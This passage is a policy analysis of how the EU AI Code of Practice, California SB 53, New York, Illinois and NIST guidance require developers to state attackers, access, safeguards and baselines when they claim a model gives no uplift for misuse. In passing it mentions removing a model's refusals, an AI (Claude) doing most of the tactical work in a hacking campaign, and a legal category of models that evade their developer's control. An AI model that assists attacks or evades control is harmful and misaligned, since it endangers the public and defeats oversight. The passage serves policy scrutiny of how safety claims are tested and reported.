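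The Code also comes close to requiring the three things that no report in the STREAM comparison fully provided: example questions, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what would change the conclusion. On example questions, it requires developers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

### The attacker in the Code

None of these measures requires the developer to name the attacker, although other parts of the Code make that hard to avoid. Signatories must develop scenarios for each serious risk, and the Code lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of risk. But it doesn't specify what a scenario must include.

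Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, puts the strongest pressure on developers to specify the attacker. Testers have to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, scaffolding, tools and more computing power. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the relevant scenario, and a developer can't show that they did without deciding who those attackers are. If the scenario involves a group with a seven-figure budget, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss, testers have to do more than spend an afternoon removing refusals.

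The tests also have to match the expected use of the model, including the tools and scaffolding in the developer's planned products. They have to account for known uses of similar models too, unless the developer can rule out similar uses of its own model. A chat test alone is therefore not enough for a model that customers will probably turn into an agent.

The Code is much more exact about people who might steal the weights. Developers have to state which threat actors their security protects against, including "non-state external threats". The glossary defines these as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no access to the target at the start. The Code doesn't define a novice who misuses a chatbot in similar detail, though doing so would have settled many of the ambiguities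 in developers' claims.

### When a European report goes out of date

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing per request, changes in how products use the model, and serious incidents. A developer that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new assessment and the updated report before customers get the changed model.

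This rule would cover a developer that tested its model only in a chat window and then released it as an agent. If another company built the agent and the change undermined the justification, the original developer would still have to update its report within a reasonable time of learning about the change.

Anthropic's August change to Fable 5's biology classifiers is a harder case. The model stayed the same, but far more biology questions reached it. Whether that materially undermines a justification depends on how much the justification relied on those questions being blocked. The developer makes this judgement first, and the public can't check it without seeing the full report.

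For its most capable models, a signatory also has to send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, even if outside conditions have. Open-weight models recently trailed closed ones by about 4 to 7 months in AISI's cyber tests, so the baseline for an unchanged model could be out of date within that time. The signatory would then have to update the report only if it recognised that its assessment had become materially inaccurate.

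### What the European public sees

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer normally has to provide it by the time the model goes on the market, but can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer has to supply an interim report with its justification for releasing the model and any major changes to the wider risks. The regulator could therefore lack most of the test results behind that justification for about three weeks.

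The public gets much less, because Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and the safeguards at a high level, and the developer can remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The measure does not require the summary to state the attacker, the tested version or the conditions under which the conclusion would fail.

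As with voluntary reports, the need to keep some details confidential doesn't justify leaving out the attacker, the access and the safeguards. But a developer could follow the Code in full and still publish a claim about misuse risk that doesn't state them.

A developer can skip even the summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model can still qualify with minor gains in capability if they don't materially raise the risk, so small increases could go undisclosed, as they can with open-weight releases. The Code limits this problem by requiring that the reference model either went through the full assessment or came out before the Code did, so a developer can't compare each exempt model with the last exempt one.

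### Catastrophic risk in California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold leaves out some models that matter for misuse. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips to train, or roughly 10²⁵ operations even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. The act apparently wouldn't have required a report on it.

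The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model has to do at least one of these things:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
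- evade the control of its developer or user.

"Expert-level" in California's definition describes the help rather than the person who receives it, so the definition covers help to novices, experts and states. But it excludes help below that level, however useful. Competent undergraduate-level teaching might greatly help someone with no training and could count as significant help under Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, but it wouldn't be expert-level assistance under California's definition.

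The clause on cyberattacks is narrower still, because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If a court considered that meaningful oversight, the clause wouldn't cover a similar campaign, no matter how much damage it did. A company could then truthfully say that its model posed no catastrophic cyber risk in the legal sense, even if the model greatly helped skilled hackers.

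The single-incident rule also excludes most harm from large numbers of small attacks. A thousand break-ins that cost $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage, but none would reach the $1 billion threshold. The definition would therefore mostly miss the high-volume, low-skill attacks that dominated Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber harm.

As its baseline, the act excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. However, the exclusion still covers information on the internet that the attacker would probably never have found or put together, which may be where a chatbot helps most.

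### What California makes developers publish

Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers also have to summarise:

- their assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
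- the other steps they took under their safety framework.

Developers can meet this requirement by including the information in a system card. The act doesn't require the report to name an attacker, an access level or the safeguards active during a test. Of the required disclosures, general restrictions on use come closest to an access level, but a reader can't tell from a ban on weapons research in the terms of service whether the testers had a chat window or the weights.

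Some of the missing conditions may appear in the safety framework, a separate document that large developers must also publish. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its risk thresholds. If the developer defines them by attacker, a reader of the report can look up the attacker there. But the act doesn't require developers to define thresholds this way or to repeat the definition in the report.

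An earlier version of the State of California's *SB 53* (2025) would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year, according to summaries of the bill's successive versions. The final act requires only that a developer describe how it "approaches" a list of topics, and it does not require an audit. Descriptions under the earlier wording might not have included the attacker either, but that wording would have been a stronger basis for asking developers to specify one.

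Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. This rule is useful, but it applies only to information that was in the document, so a developer that never described the attacker doesn't have to explain the omission.

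### When a true sentence could mislead

The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The ban could apply to a press release or an interview, because it isn't limited to the transparency report. It doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

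This part of the act is the most likely to affect claims that don't specify the attacker, the access and the safeguards. Suppose a company's tests show that science graduates can make a dangerous pathogen with the model once somebody removes its refusals. The company then publishes the weights and announces that the model gives "no meaningful uplift to novices", based on a test with the refusals on. The announcement would be misleading in the ordinary sense and hard to defend as reasonable.

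Other cases are less clear. If the company had never tested the model without refusals, it could say that it believed its claim. A court would have to decide whether that belief was reasonable, given how easily people remove refusals from open weights. The claim about novices could also be true, but if the company did not mention large gains for experts, many readers would take the claim as reassurance about the model as a whole.

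The rule therefore gives developers a reason to state their conditions, because a claim limited to stated conditions is harder to attack as misleading. But it doesn't require them to, and a vague claim has the advantage of being hard to prove false.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has largely the same wording as California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the 2025 text with a version that copies California's definition of catastrophic risk, list of report contents and ban on misleading statements. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the amendment brought the two states' laws closer together.

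Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, also uses the phrase "expert-level assistance". The bill as it left the state Senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same report contents as the other two, so none of the three laws requires developers to state the attacker, the access level or the safeguards. They differ in other ways:

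| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | As in California |
| Risk summaries | Any format | Any format | Machine-readable |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

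(The Illinois entries on frameworks, summaries and incidents follow the Senate's text.)

New York's "in detail" requirement might lead to fuller frameworks, but it doesn't apply to the summary of a particular model's results. New York has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. If that power extends far enough, the office could fill part of the gap without a new law by specifying what a risk summary has to contain.

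Illinois calls for machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could use these to compare every developer's claims, but it couldn't recover test conditions that developers hadn't written down. For example, one developer might test experts with the model's refusals turned off, while another tests students with refusals turned on. If both reported "no uplift", a database would record the same finding for each.

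The Illinois audit requirement could help more. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Under the Senate's text, the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

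The auditor mainly checks compliance rather than repeating the tests. If a developer's framework promises to test every open-weight model after malicious fine-tuning, the auditor can find out whether the developer did so, but a developer that made no such promise can pass the audit without running the test.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

The most complete list of conditions in an American document is in voluntary guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, January 2025) recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities bear on each task, and the harm itself.

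According to a footnote, the same capability may need several profiles. A criminal group and a state might both use a model to find software flaws, but in different ways. This supports stating risk by class of attacker, which none of the three state laws requires.

For each profile, the draft advises developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm, considering the possible number of attackers and their motives. It also advises them to estimate the model's marginal risk compared with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. California's exclusion for public information does not cover information available only from such models. If an attacker could get the same dangerous advice from a free open-weight model, a developer could report little marginal risk under the draft and still have a catastrophic risk to report in California.

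Under the draft, developers testing safeguards should also consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the weights, and find the lowest level at which the testers succeed. They should consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. For each exercise, the draft suggests recording the testers' expertise, resources, time and access. If the testers have less time or skill than a real attacker would, the developer should compensate by making the testers' task easier.

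A developer that followed all this could easily write a scoped claim. But the draft lets developers decide whether to keep this documentation internal or share it with the public or selected parties. If details are sensitive, developers can share them only with national security authorities.

### "No meaningful uplift to novices" under each text

The table shows what each text would require a developer to disclose alongside the claim "This model provides no meaningful uplift to novices." NIST's text would only recommend the disclosure.

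| Condition | EU report to the AI Office | EU public summary | State laws' public reports | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | Indirectly, through scenarios and elicitation | No | No | Yes |
| Access level | Versions and expected uses | No | General restrictions on use only | Yes |
| Safeguards during tests | Yes, with a comparison | High-level description of the safeguards | No | Yes |
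| Baseline | Human scores, where applicable | No | No | Existing tools and models |
| What would make the claim out of date | Yes | No | No | Plans for updating |

In California, a large developer could probably meet the duty to summarise its assessments, results and outside testing with a statement like this invented one: "We assessed the model for biological risk under our safety framework. It provides no meaningful uplift to novices. Two outside organisations took part in the tests." A reader would learn that the model had been tested, but not who the novices were or how many of their questions the model had refused.

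The same developer would have to add much more in a report to the AI Office. It might explain (again invented) that the novices were science graduates using a version of the model with web search and without refusals, that they did no better than graduates with a search engine, and that the result would no longer hold if the developer connected the model to laboratory equipment. It would also have to address skilled attackers, because the Code's definition of chemical and biological risk covers both lowering the barriers for attackers and increasing the harm they can do, and a model can increase that harm even if novices gain nothing from it.

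None of the texts defines "meaningful". The Code comes closest by requiring measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, but developers choose the tiers. Two companies could therefore comply fully and use "meaningful" differently.

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission issued information requests in August 2026, but it uses these to gather evidence, and they don't establish that a company has broken the rules. Model reports go to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders may not learn whether a report omitted a condition unless the Commission takes public action.

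The AI Office also needs enough specialists to read the reports critically. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments. A regulator without that knowledge could easily accept a weak test as state of the art.

Under California's act, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the act, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The act bans all frontier developers from making misleading statements, but its penalty clause names only the large ones.

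New York and Illinois can't enforce their laws until January 2027. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026). Latham & Watkins report the same limits for Illinois.

Reports of serious incidents could eventually show which attackers and safeguards matter in practice. The European Code requires them to include the chain of events, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. California asks for the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The public will see only anonymised totals, which California is due to publish from 2027 and New York from 2028.

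Outsiders will struggle to prove that a vague claim is misleading, because usually only people inside the company know the missing conditions. Employees are better placed to do so, and California protects staff who manage the risk of serious safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that their employer has broken the act. An evaluator who knew that the company had run its reassuring test with the model's refusals on, and had left out a worse result with them off, could report the omission.
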